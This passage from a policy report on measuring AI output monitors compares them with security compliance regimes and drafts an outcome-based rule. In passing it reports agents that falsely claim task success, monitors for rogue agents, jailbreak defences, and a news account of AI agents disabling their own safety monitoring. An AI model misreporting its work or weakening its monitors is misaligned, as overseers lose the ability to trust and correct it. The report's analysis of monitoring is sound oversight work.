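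Cases like Target's, however many there are, cannot show whether certification reduces breaches, because they leave out the firms that had no breach. Suppose that 1,000 certified firms suffer 20 breaches a year and 1,000 similar firms without certificates suffer 50. The certified firms have 60 per cent fewer breaches, but there are still 20 cases like Target's each year. If 10,000 firms held certificates, there would be 200 such cases a year, four times as many as among the uncertified firms, even though the breach rate for certified firms had not changed.

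Famous cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Large companies are more likely to hold certificates, more attractive to attackers and more newsworthy when something goes wrong. Regulators don't write long reports about attacks that were contained quickly. The cases can show how a monitor fails and, in Target's case, that a recent certificate did not prevent the failure. The Israeli and British figures are better evidence of how often compliance helps, despite their confounders.

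### How far the comparison with AI carries

Security teams face opponents who look for whatever the monitor misses, but most bad AI outputs do not come from an opponent. When a chatbot invents a refund deadline, nobody is hiding the error, and it may recur until someone corrects the source. Simple sampling should therefore work better on such errors than it would against attackers. Some people do deliberately try to make AI systems misbehave, and they adapt much as hackers do, so a monitor that catches their current methods may miss the ones they develop later.

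Bad answers from the customer-service assistant are also far more frequent than hospital breaches. The hospital data had about one breach for every 50 hospitals per year, so researchers needed thousands of hospitals and nine years to find a pattern. The assistant gives 500 bad answers a day, so its owner could compare two monitors within a week. That makes it easier to write a measured result into a rule. This advantage is smaller for the rarest and worst outputs, such as advice that could kill someone, which a single company may see only a few times a year.

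Failure is harder to define for AI than for information security. Everyone agrees that something has gone wrong if a stranger copies a pension database, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a CV-screening tool gave an applicant too low a score. Security researchers do not have a single measure either. About 2 per cent of the hospitals had a reported breach in a typical year, while 46 per cent of the Israeli firms had handled an incident, largely because the survey of those firms counted unsuccessful attempts. A rule on output monitoring would need a much tighter definition of failure than that survey used.

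Companies also have less time to act on a bad AI answer than Capita had to act on its security alert. Capita had more than four hours before the attacker gained control of an administrator account, and a week before the theft began, whereas a customer may follow bad advice about cleaning products within a minute of reading it. But a bad answer usually harms only one customer, while Capita's neglect of one alert exposed the data of millions of people.

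The lessons about organisations carry over best from information security to AI, because they depend little on the technology. An AI monitor also needs enough people on duty, and those people need a reason to believe its alarms.

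## How well output monitors work and how well that can be measured

Reviewers will take a monitor's alarms seriously only if enough of the alarms are correct. The share that are correct depends on the monitor's error rates and, to a surprising extent, on how rare bad outputs are.

Suppose that 100 of the customer-service assistant's 500 daily bad answers are harmful, meaning they could injure a customer or cost one a lot of money. The company buys a monitor designed to detect only these, with a detection rate of 95 per cent and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. It flags 95 of the 100 harmful answers, but it also flags 1 per cent of the other 99,900 answers, which adds 999 false alarms. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9 per cent, are real.

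In general, the share of alarms that are real is

*dh* / (*dh* + *f*(1 − *h*))

where *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *h* the share of outputs that are harmful. When *h* is tiny, *f* matters most. Raising the detection rate from 95 to 99 per cent leaves the share of real alarms at about 9 per cent, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent raises it to 49.

The formula implies that when a company improves its assistant, a smaller share of the same monitor's alarms will be real. If harmful answers fall from 100 a day to 10, that share will be below 1 per cent. Some problems are that rare in practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01 per cent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warns that a useful detection rate means tolerating some false alarms.

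If a reviewer needs five minutes to deal with each alarm (an assumption, since the time will vary), 1,094 alarms a day take 91 hours, 83 of them spent on false alarms. If each reviewer spends 30 hours a week on alarms, the company needs about 21 reviewers. At €40,000 each, they would cost more than twice the €400,000 budgeted for a working monitor in the certificate example. With a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, four reviewers would be enough. If the company hires four but keeps the monitor with the higher false alarm rate, most alarms will wait, as they did at Capita.

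### Rules, classifiers, judges and samples

The simplest monitors are rules, such as lists of forbidden words or patterns. They need little computing power, and an inspector can read them. They detect credit card numbers well but do badly with anything that depends on meaning. *StepShield* (2026) compares monitors that watch for AI agents going rogue. Its rule-based monitor caught 86 per cent of the rogue runs but also flagged 78 per cent of the acceptable ones.

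A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and gives each output a score. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier from their own company, Reflection, against seven open models on a benchmark they also built. They set every model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5 per cent of safe items. Reflection's classifier caught 93.2 per cent of harmful responses, and the next best model caught 65.7 per cent. Averages can hide poor performance on particular topics. Reflection's classifier caught 78.6 per cent of harmful user requests overall, but only 61.1 per cent of those about chemical weapons.

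The third kind of monitor is a language model that acts as a judge. It reads the output along with written instructions and gives a verdict. A company can change what the judge looks for by rewriting the instructions, and can give it the current refund policy to check answers against. However, many judges give few scores between a clear yes and a clear no. Reasoning models tend to give scores close to 0 or 1, so a threshold high enough to remove the false alarms also discards many real violations. In Ovalle and colleagues' test, GLM-5.3-Flash had the second-best F1 score on responses but caught only 48.3 per cent of the harmful ones under the 5 per cent limit.

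Monitors do even worse when fewer false alarms are allowed. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) compares a small classifier with a guard model that reasons before deciding. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the classifier caught 44.8 per cent of harmful items and the reasoning guard caught 10.1 per cent. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports much better figures for its own classifier, on a test of 607 items.

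| Monitor and test | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that would be real if one output in 1,000 were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, rogue agents (*StepShield*) | 86% | 78% | 0.1% |
| Language-model judge, rogue agents (*StepShield*) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Trained classifier, harmful responses (Ovalle and colleagues) | 93.2% | 5% | 1.8% |
| Small classifier, harmful content (*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*) | 44.8% | 1% | 4.3% |
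| Reasoning guard, same test | 10.1% | 1% | 1.0% |
| Trained classifier, policy violations (*COGNIT-Guard*) | 98.4% | 0.42% | 19% |
| General model without special training, same test | 84.6% | 35.7% | 0.2% |

The last column applies each pair of rates to the assistant's traffic. It is only an illustration, because none of these tests used customer-service answers and the tests differ too much to rank the monitors. It does show how much better a monitor can look when violations are common in the test. About 8 per cent of the runs in *StepShield* were rogue, and at that rate 60 per cent of the judge's alarms are real. At a rate of one in 1,000, fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms are real. *COGNIT-Guard*'s test had more violations than safe items, and its low false alarm rate is based on only 238 safe items, one of which was wrongly flagged. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.3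 per cent, which would mean about 2,300 false alarms a day.

A judge can also miss most of the failures it is meant to detect. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies agents that report success on tasks they have not completed. When each method could flag 10 per cent of runs, the best judge found 13 per cent of the false reports, and a trained detector found 72 per cent. The detector took about a millisecond per run and the judge about four seconds. Half of the detector's alarms were still false, and flagging 10 per cent of the assistant's answers would produce 10,000 alarms a day.

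Human reviewers can consider things that no program checks, but they can read only a sample. If they read a random 1,000 of the 100,000 daily answers, they will see on average one of the 100 harmful ones, a detection rate of at most 1 per cent. Like the recruiter's review of rejected CVs, such a sample is better for measuring errors than for catching them, though it would have to be large to measure failures this rare.

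### Getting false alarms down

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms built up at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. Its language-model judges look for failures such as mishandled crises, false facts and excessive praise. Over six months, the judges recorded 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations. A second model re-examined those failures and could not confirm 94 per cent of them.

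The team made several changes to 21 of its judges. For most kinds of failure, a judge had to reach the same verdict on several runs before it raised a flag. The team also chose the best model for each kind of failure and rewrote many of the instructions so that only clear failures counted. On 2,482 invented test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002, of which 24 were real, to 88, of which 43 were real. The judges also caught all 570 cases that the team had designed to be unmistakably bad.

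This is an impressive improvement, but the team tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases, and nobody knows how many borderline failures they now miss. Requiring runs to agree makes a judge miss more bad answers. If each run catches 95 per cent of them and the runs are independent, all three runs will agree on only 86 per cent. Runs of the same model tend to repeat the same mistakes, which reduces both this loss and the benefit of requiring agreement. Rohlfs and colleagues use the method to decide what to fix in their products, and say it would be wrong for a monitor that protects users directly.

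Anthropic has reported low refusal rates for filters that work in real time. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The first prototype refused too many harmless requests, and an updated version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent on real traffic. For the assistant, that would mean about 50 refusals a day instead of 380, including any that were justified. These are the developer's own figures, and the filters target jailbreaks aimed at dangerous information, which is a narrower category than bad advice in general.

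Part of the improvement came from using two classifiers in sequence. Anthropic explains that the first, which uses little compute, screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a second that is more accurate but uses more compute. The first classifier can then be allowed more false alarms, because users never see them. Suppose that the assistant's first classifier catches 98 per cent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It sends about 5,100 answers a day to the second. If the second confirms 97 per cent of the real cases and 2 per cent of the false ones, reviewers receive 95 real alarms and 100 false ones. That is a manageable number, but the calculation assumes that the two classifiers don't tend to make the same mistakes.

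An operator can also set the threshold to keep the false alarm rate below a chosen ceiling. Schirmer and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on mathematical problems, where the right answer is known. Nearly all of them stayed below the ceiling, but one method exceeded ceilings of 5 and 10 per cent with one of the models. A company could do the same if it had reliable labels for a sample of its own traffic.

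### Why bad advice is hard to label

Reviewers will usually agree on whether an answer contains a credit card number or complies with the refund policy. Advice about cleaning products is harder to judge because it may be safe for one product and dangerous for a similar one, or may leave out a warning that one expert considers essential and another thinks obvious. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test for language-model monitors, includes sycophancy, another hard-to-label failure, in which a model tells users what they want to hear.

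Mental health is an extreme case of expert disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses using the same rubric. Their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as the minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a monitor matters most. Interviews showed that much of the disagreement came from different clinical philosophies, such as putting safety first or keeping the person engaged. Averaging their ratings could therefore produce a standard that none of them holds.

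More precise instructions seem to help raters agree. *VERA-MH* (2026), a test of how chatbots handle suicide risk, leads the rater through narrow questions in a set order. Clinicians who used it reached an agreement of 0.77, and language-model judges agreed with clinicians about as well. The tasks and statistics differ from those in the psychiatrists' study, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the rubric. A rubric can also lead raters to agree on the wrong answer, but it at least lets others see what standard they applied.

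Language-model judges can err by being too strict or too lenient. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) tested the VERA-MH rubric and found that, in the most common disagreement, the judge gave a rating of high potential for harm where clinicians gave one of best practice. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) found that judges tended to be more lenient than clinicians. Afrasyab removed the second half of users' final messages in medical conversations to test whether AI models would recognise that they lacked information. Four language-model judges approved between 66 and 84 per cent of 50 responses, while one independent clinician approved 52 per cent and another 70 per cent. A company therefore can't correct its judge's score by subtracting a standard amount.

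Human experts are an imperfect standard for judging monitors. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found that a jury of language models agreed with a panel of experts more closely than a second human panel did. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time about whether a response was desirable. A rule that requires a monitor to match clinicians' labels 95 per cent of the time may therefore require more agreement than clinicians could reach themselves.

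Some failures don't appear in any single output. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be spread over many messages in an otherwise ordinary conversation. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an email outside the company. Each step may be harmless, but together they may leak confidential data. A monitor that scores outputs one at a time could pass every test that uses single bad answers and still miss the leak. To find it, the monitor would need a record linking the email to the data it came from. Janssen points out that an ordinary action log does not contain this link.

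### What disagreement does to a measured rate

Suppose two reviewers label the same 1,000 answers, and the company's monitor has flagged 80 of them. The stricter reviewer considers 100 answers bad, and the monitor flagged 70 of those, so its detection rate is 70 per cent. The more lenient reviewer counts only the 60 clearest cases as bad, and the monitor flagged 57 of those, so its detection rate is 95 per cent. If the pass mark were 90 per cent, the monitor would pass only under the lenient reviewer's labels. Its false alarm rate would also change, from 1.1 per cent under the strict labels to 2.4 per cent under the lenient ones.

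As with China's refusal tests, a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a language-model judge caught 91.5 to 95.2 per cent of the counselling replies that human annotators considered harmful, but its agreement with them, after allowing for chance, was only 0.33 to 0.39. The allowance for chance matters because two raters who each call 90 per cent of replies harmful at random will agree 82 per cent of the time.

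An imperfect judge also distorts estimates of how often the assistant fails. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives a formula that links the failure rate a judge reports to the true one:

reported rate = *f* + (*d* − *f*) × true rate

Here *d* and *f* are the judge's own detection and false alarm rates. Suppose 0.5 per cent of the assistant's answers are bad, and the judge detects 95 per cent of bad answers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of good ones. It will then report that 1.47 per cent of answers are bad. At 100,000 answers a day, that is 1,470 bad answers instead of the true 500.

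A company that knows *d* and *f* can calculate the true rate. It can estimate both by having people label a small set of answers and comparing the judge's verdicts with their labels. But when failures are rare, a small error in the false alarm rate causes a large error in the result. If the company estimates the false alarm rate at 1 per cent when it is really 1.2 per cent, it will calculate about 710 bad answers a day. The correction also treats the human labels as correct, so it doesn't account for disagreement between the labellers.

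### Scores that stop being true

A measured rate applies to one monitor watching one model. At MagicSchool, a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy judge, and the pass rate fell from 97 to 11 per cent in a day. It took the team time to establish that the measurement had changed and the products had not become worse.

Updating the monitored model can have a similar effect. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes a test for this effect on probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal signals. The test compares the false alarm rate before and after the update, with the alarm threshold kept fixed. A probe counts as damaged if the rate at least doubles or falls to half or less. For the assistant, a doubling from 1 to 2 per cent would add 999 false alarms a day. A fall would leave reviewers with fewer false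 alarms to check, but it could also mean that the probe had become less sensitive to harmful answers.

OpenAI reported that AI agents weakened its safety monitoring while carrying out routine tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The share of time that a monitor is running is therefore also worth measuring.

### The missing standards

Developers choose their own tests, so a buyer can't easily compare the results. Ovalle and colleagues allowed a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* allowed 1 per cent, and *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* instead fixed the share of all runs that a method could flag.

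NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues, found the same lack of common methods. It draws on their three workshops and a review of 87 papers. Participants said they had no trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods and tools, and one said it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". The report collects experts' views and does not test any monitors, so it is good evidence that practitioners lack agreed methods, but not that every existing method fails.

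The table applies the report's six categories of monitoring to the assistant.

| Category | Question it answers | Would it reveal a false refund deadline? |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Yes, if someone compares answers with the policy |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | No |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent and of high quality? | Perhaps, through customer feedback |
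| Security | Is the system safe from attacks and misuse? | Only if an attacker caused it |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and directives? | Only if the check covers false statements to customers |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Very unlikely |

The report also describes barriers that better classifiers would not remove, including privacy. A reviewer who checks advice about cleaning products may have to read about a customer's asthma. Deleting such details protects the customer but may remove what the reviewer needs to judge the advice. The company could instead keep the data on its own machines, but that may limit it to smaller models. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) tested how well four models small enough to run on a laptop could judge legal compliance. They agreed with the labels on 49 cases between 51.5 and 69.1 per cent of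 the time, and changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points.

Cost is another barrier to monitoring. Workshop participants said it may deter some organisations, especially when monitoring needs people or when agents work on long tasks. Monitoring also takes computing power. Anthropic's early classifiers added 23 per cent to the computing needed, and a later version that read both sides of the conversation added a further 50 per cent. The company then adopted the two-stage design. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the findings, lists the balance between automated and human-checked monitoring as an open question.

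Finally, which measures are useful depends on what the AI system is used for. A test of refund deadlines does not help the retailer that screens CVs, and one participant said that differing metrics made it hard to build shared monitoring tools. This is a smaller obstacle for a single company than for a standards body, because the company only has to cover its own uses.

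## Security rules that specify results

Information security regulators have much the same measurement problem as AI regulators. The firms they oversee run very different systems, and nobody can count the attacks a firm failed to notice. Even so, some security rules refer to results. A British framework describes what good monitoring achieves, and the payment card standard lets firms meet a stated objective in their own way. EU law requires large banks to let testers attack their live systems, and an American scheme for cloud services calls for automated evidence that safeguards work.

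### Judging alerts by outcome in the UK

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's technical authority on cyber security, publishes the Cyber Assessment Framework for organisations that provide essential services. Nearly all UK cyber regulators use it, according to Rowe's *NCSC updates Cyber Assessment Framework*. The current version, *Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0*, breaks 14 principles into 41 outcomes. An assessor marks each outcome "achieved", "not achieved" or, in some cases, "partially achieved".

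The outcome for alerts is that the organisation reliably identifies signs of a possible incident in its monitoring data and raises an alert where appropriate. A table of "indicators of good practice" helps the assessor decide whether the organisation achieves this. An organisation that does so normally monitors its logs continuously in near real time. It also tests its alerts regularly to check that they are prompt and reliable and that staff can tell real incidents from false alarms. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires checks on whether controls work, but it lets the organisation decide what counts as working.

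Another outcome concerns the people who handle the alerts. Having more alerts than they can cope with is normally enough by itself for a mark of "not achieved". Capita's understaffed security centre would probably have received that mark.

NCSC warns assessors not to use the indicators as an inflexible checklist. The indicators are meant to inform expert judgement, do not cover everything, and will not all suit every organisation. But the format encourages box-ticking, because all the positive indicators should normally be present and any one negative indicator is normally enough to fail. *Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF) v4.0 Explained* (Hudson, 2025) counts 108 new indicators in the latest version, so the checklist is now longer. More encouragingly, NCC Group's *Introducing the Cyber Assessment Framework 4* stresses that organisations will now need to show that their controls are effective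 against sophisticated attackers, as well as in place.

GovAssure, the scheme for the government's own critical systems, combines self-assessment with outside review. A department assesses its system and writes a summary for each outcome. UK Government Security's *GovAssure detailed contributing outcome summary guidance* limits each summary to 1,500 words, so a department that covered all 41 outcomes could write 61,500 words about one system. An independent reviewer then reads the summaries and evidence and can raise or lower the marks. The template in UK Government Security's *GovAssure format example Independent Assurance Review Report* (2026) ends with a table of risks and recommendations. A reviewer who works mainly from documents has difficulty finding out what a monitor missed, as an ISO auditor does.

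NCSC has no regulatory powers and leaves others to set the target level, so the consequences of a poor mark depend on the regulator. The most useful part of the framework, the indicator about testing alerts, appears only under "achieved". A regulator that asked for "partially achieved" would therefore not be asking for those tests. Under an earlier version of the framework, the NHS Data Security and Protection Toolkit set health organisations a target of only "partially achieved" for the outcome on monitoring coverage.

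The framework also sets no detection rate. If an organisation's monitoring catches six of ten planted attacks in its own test, two experts could reasonably disagree about whether its alerts are reliable.

### Meeting an objective in the payment card standard

Version 4 of PCI DSS, the standard behind the website scans that passed a deliberately flawed shop, added a second way to comply. A firm can meet a requirement as written, or it can use the "customised approach" and meet the requirement's objective by its own means. For example, the standard requires firms to review their most important logs at least once a day. The objective is to identify suspicious activity quickly enough to limit the harm, and a firm could meet it with its own method and schedule.

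According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Roles and Responsibilities for the Customized Approach*, the firm must first document its control, show through a risk analysis that the control protects at least as well as the written requirement, test it, and describe how it will keep checking that the control works. The text of the standard on the website WithPCI also requires senior management to approve the documents and the firm to repeat the analysis at least every 12 months.

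Up to this point, the approach resembles ISO/IEC 42001, but the assessor's role is different. WithPCI explains that the standard contains no ready-made tests for customised controls, because each control is different. The assessor therefore has to design and run tests for each one and decide whether it meets the objective. If it does not, the assessor cannot record the requirement as "in place", and the firm must improve the control or go back to the requirement as written. An ISO auditor, by contrast, may accept a company's own test report.

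An assessor could test a log monitor by staging a suspicious login and timing the response, but the standard does not require this test. Schellman, a security assessment firm, expects customers to provide evidence including policies, procedures, system settings, logs and screenshots. Much of this evidence would show that a control exists, but not how often it works.

Practitioners see the approach as suited to capable firms. Verizon's *Enhanced validation methods and procedures* warns that customised controls need mature management and may have unintended consequences and blind spots. Verizon also expects firms to agree on the tests with their assessor. This gives firms a say in how they are assessed, although the standard bars assessors from testing controls they helped design. The PCI Security Standards Council, which publishes the standard, likewise says in *PCI DSS v4.0 Compensating Controls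 vs Customized Approach* that the approach works best for firms with strong risk management.

Many firms cannot use it, because, as Schellman points out, it is closed to those that assess themselves, including most online shops. For some requirements, no firm can use it. *PCI DSS 4.0 Introduces Transformational Change*, by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, gives the example of the ban on storing sensitive authentication data after a payment has gone through. A fixed rule makes sense there, because thieves cannot steal this data from a firm that does not keep it.

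Version 4 also requires firms to promptly detect failures of their critical security controls, raise an alert and deal with them (requirement 10.7). These controls include intrusion detection, malware protection and logging. The firm must restore the control, record how long it was down and why, and check whether anything went wrong in the meantime. The expired certificate at Equifax is the kind of fault this rule addresses. A similar rule for AI would be less useful against a monitor that runs every day but misses most bad answers. The rule also sets no specific time limit for "promptly".

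### Attacking a bank to see who notices

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires important financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which skilled testers imitate real attackers and try to break into the firm's live systems. The European Central Bank (ECB) oversees the tests of the large banks it supervises. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), these banks normally undergo a test at least once every three years. The detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) also cover the largest payment firms, insurers and trading venues, among others.

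Before the attack, a separate firm researches who might target the bank and how. The bank selects at least three scenarios and hires the testers, but the authority approves the test plan and can block unsuitable testers. The testers then have at least 12 weeks to reach agreed targets inside the bank's critical systems. A small control team and a few others keep the test secret from the bank's defenders, known as the blue team, because staff who expect an attack would be more alert than usual.

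The test continues even if one side is clearly winning. If the testers get stuck, the control team may give them information or access so that they can try the next stage. This way, a bank with a strong outer defence still finds out whether anyone would notice an intruder who got past it. If the defenders spot the testers, the control team looks for a way to continue the test in secret.

Within ten weeks of the attack's end, the blue team must report which of the testers' actions it detected at each step, with the matching log entries. If the testers took 40 actions and the blue team detected 14, its detection rate was 35 per cent. Very few organisations with AI monitors could produce such a figure. The testers also report what they saw the defenders do in response, and the two sides replay the attack together. The reports and the replay cover all four steps of the monitoring chain, including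 the response, where Capita failed.

The bank must then produce a remediation plan. For each shortcoming, the plan gives the cause, the remedy, the expected completion date and the staff responsible.

But the regulation sets no minimum detection rate. The ECB issues an attestation that the bank carried out the test as required, not that its defences performed well. A bank whose blue team detected none of the 40 actions could still receive one. Its supervisors would assess the results and the remediation plan, so a terrible performance would have consequences, though the regulation does not specify them. The ECB can respond more directly to a badly run test by ending it and requiring the bank to repeat it. If word of the test leaks to the defenders, the bank may lose its attestation.

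There is a good argument for leaving out a pass mark. The ECB describes the test as a way for banks to learn about their strengths and weaknesses, and a bank that feared failing would have a reason to choose easy scenarios or tip off its defenders. The secrecy rules and the authority's control over the plan would limit this, but the bank's own staff know the most about its weak points and could still steer the test away from them.

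These tests are expensive. BAUER GROUP's *RTS (EU) 2025/1190*, a guide by a company that is not itself subject to the tests, puts the typical cost at €150,000 to €500,000 and the typical duration at 9 to 14 months. Spread over three years, the cost is about €50,000 to €167,000 a year. Attacking live systems also risks crashes and lost data, so the control team can suspend the test.

Qualified testers may be hard to find. The leader of an external team needs at least five years' experience, at least two other members need two years each, and the team members need at least five earlier assignments between them. DORA TLPT, a website about these tests, reports that some experienced providers were booked into 2027 by the middle of 2026. Sahib, in *Choosing a DORA TLPT provider*, complains that many firms now advertise the service without having run a test under the established European or British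 schemes. Both claims benefit experienced testers, so they are weak evidence of how severe the shortage is.

The Commission anticipated the problem, however. In exceptional circumstances, a financial firm may hire testers who do not meet all the criteria if it takes steps to reduce the added risk. Some firms can also use their own staff for two out of every three tests. But FMA's *DORA*, a page from Austria's financial regulator, confirms that the banks the ECB supervises directly must always use external testers.

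### Automated evidence in the US cloud scheme

FedRAMP is the US government's scheme for checking the security of cloud services that federal agencies use. Its older route relies heavily on written descriptions of security controls. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced that a newer route, FedRAMP 20x, left its pilot stage in June 2026. The older route will close to new applicants in June 2027. Certificates come in four classes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that class A is transitional, while B, C and D replace the old low, moderate and high levels.

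Under 20x, a provider must demonstrate a set of "key security indicators". The indicators for monitoring, in FedRAMP's *Monitoring, Logging, and Auditing* (2026), mostly describe activities. One of them reads, in full, "Logs are persistently reviewed and audited." A provider could satisfy that wording by reviewing its logs every day, even if it missed every attack in them. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* presents the indicators as measures of real outcomes, but says that the scheme is "intentionally vague" about what providers should do and rarely sets specific numbers.

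The rules on evidence are much stronger. FedRAMP's guidance for assessors distinguishes verification, which checks whether the provider did what it documented, from validation, which checks whether this produces the intended result. FedRAMP warns that documents alone "cannot prove that a measure exists or works". In an example from FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), a provider must show that it has configured a firewall to block certain traffic and that the firewall is blocking it. For a Class C certificate, an independent assessor must check both kinds of evidence at least once a year by examining the technology itself, not only documents or screenshots.

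Much of the checking between assessments has to be automatic. FedRAMP (2026) requires at least two automated methods for each indicator in Class C and four in Class D, and recommends one in Class B. Class C providers must also supply daily figures for up to a year (FedRAMP, *Security Decision Record*, 2026). These figures can quickly reveal that a monitor has stopped working. If Equifax had published a daily count of the encrypted traffic it inspected, the count would have dropped when the certificate expired.

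An automated check can still measure the wrong thing. For log review, one script might check each morning that an analyst opened and closed the list of alerts. Another might plant a harmless simulated attack and check that it triggers an alert. Only the second tests whether the review catches anything, but a provider could count both towards its two methods.

FedRAMP lets providers leave a rule unmet if they explain why, describe the risk to customers and have a senior official accept the decision. ISO/IEC 42001 similarly lets managers accept risks, but under FedRAMP customers can see the explanation. The assessor must also report any failures and disputes, and the provider must pass these on without changing their meaning. FedRAMP wants providers to compete for agencies' business by publishing better measurements. This could work well for buyers who read the figures closely, but providers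 that choose their own metrics will be hard to compare.

Early experience is mixed. In the first pilot, FedRAMP accepted providers' own statements on matters such as security staffing, and said it would expect automated proof in the next phase. According to Schellman's *FedRAMP 20x Decoded* (2026), FedRAMP reportedly rejected pilot applications that were less than about 70 per cent automated. This rare numerical threshold measures the share of checks that run automatically, not how well the provider's security works. Most providers were only partly automated in September 2026. Schellman found that the biggest obstacle was producing documents in a format that computers can read, which is still paperwork even when it is automated.

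The rules show signs of drift too. In October 2026, FedRAMP downgraded the Class B duty to supply historical figures to a recommendation. The 2026 rules also added hundreds of provisions, and assessors must check every one that applies. FedRAMP expects most of these checks to be "quick and simple", which would make them similar to a checklist.

The new FedRAMP route may be cheaper than the old one. *FedRAMP 20x complete guide*, by the vendor Platform28, estimates that the new route costs $145,000 to $360,000, compared with $500,000 to more than $2 million for the old one. Schellman nevertheless sees little rush to switch among its clients on the old route.

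### How far each rule commits to a result

The table sets the four security rules against the elements of an outcome-based requirement.

| Rule | Result for monitoring | How someone measures it | Level required | After a poor result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Assessment Framework | Reliable detection and alerts | Expert judgement, guided by indicators | Described in words; the regulator picks the target | Up to the regulator |
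| PCI DSS customised approach | The objective behind each requirement | Tests designed and run by the assessor | The objective, usually without a number | The requirement is not "in place" |
| Threat-led penetration testing | None beyond completing the test | A secret attack on live systems | None | A remediation plan, which supervisors assess |
| FedRAMP 20x | Mostly activities, such as reviewing logs | Automated checks and independent assessment | Mostly left to the provider | Disclosure to customers, or an accepted exception |

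The PCI DSS customised approach comes closest to a true outcome rule. A firm must meet a stated objective instead of the written requirement, an assessor tests whether it does, and a control that fails does not count. However, words such as "quickly" leave the assessor to decide what is good enough. The Cyber Assessment Framework also states outcomes, but it relies on judgement rather than measurement.

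Threat-led penetration testing is a process rule, since a bank complies by completing the test and planning repairs. It also produces the best measurement of the four. For monitoring, FedRAMP 20x is largely a process rule worded as an outcome rule, although its requirement for evidence from working systems goes well beyond most process rules.

None of these rules sets a minimum detection rate, and even China's pass rates for AI outputs apply to a model's answers, not to the monitor. Security has a practical reason for omitting one. The 40 actions in the bank test belong to one attack, and they are not equally important. A blue team that detects 14 of them may stop the testers at the second step, while one that detects 30 may still let them reach the payment system. The percentage detected is therefore a poor guide to which bank is safer. The customer-service assistant's bad answers are mostly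 separate events, each affecting a different customer, so the share that a monitor catches is closer to the share of harm it could prevent.

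## How to write an outcome-based monitoring requirement

The customer-service assistant's bad answers are mostly separate events, so a rule can sensibly set the share that a monitor must catch. Setting that share achieves little unless the rule also covers the steps before and after detection and assigns someone to check the results. The draft below is an invented example, and a regulator could reasonably choose other figures. It covers the assistant's 100 harmful answers a day and leaves the other 400 bad answers to the company.

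### A draft for the customer-service assistant

| Part | Illustrative wording | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | Harmful answers are advice that could injure someone who follows it, and false statements that could cost a customer €100 or more. | The company counts only swear words |
| Coverage | The company shall check at least 98 per cent of each month's answers, across all channels. | The monitor watches the website but not the phone app |
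| Detection | The monitor shall flag at least 280 of 300 planted answers of each kind. | The monitor runs but misses most harmful answers |
| False alarms | The monitor shall flag no more than 1 per cent of acceptable answers. | The monitor flags everything |
| Response | The company shall hold back flagged dangerous advice until someone has checked it, and correct at least 90 per cent of flagged costly statements within ten minutes. | Alerts wait for days, as at Capita |
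| Uptime | The monitor shall run for at least 99.5 per cent of the time that the assistant is in use. Whenever it stops, the assistant shall pass questions about dangerous products to staff. | An update disconnects the monitor and nobody notices |
| Tester | An accreditation body shall assign an independent tester, who receives a fixed fee. | The company picks a lenient tester |
| Frequency | The tester shall test every six months, without notice. The company shall run a shorter test after each change to the model or the monitor. | The last result describes a system that no longer exists |
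| Failure | The company shall pass dangerous questions to staff until it passes a new test. After two failures in a row, it loses its certificate. | A bad score leads only to a plan |

The €100 limit is arbitrary, but it makes labelling easier. Two testers could disagree about whether a false statement is serious, but they can usually work out how much money a customer would lose by believing it. Dangerous advice is harder to define, so the tester should plant only answers that at least two qualified people have independently called dangerous.

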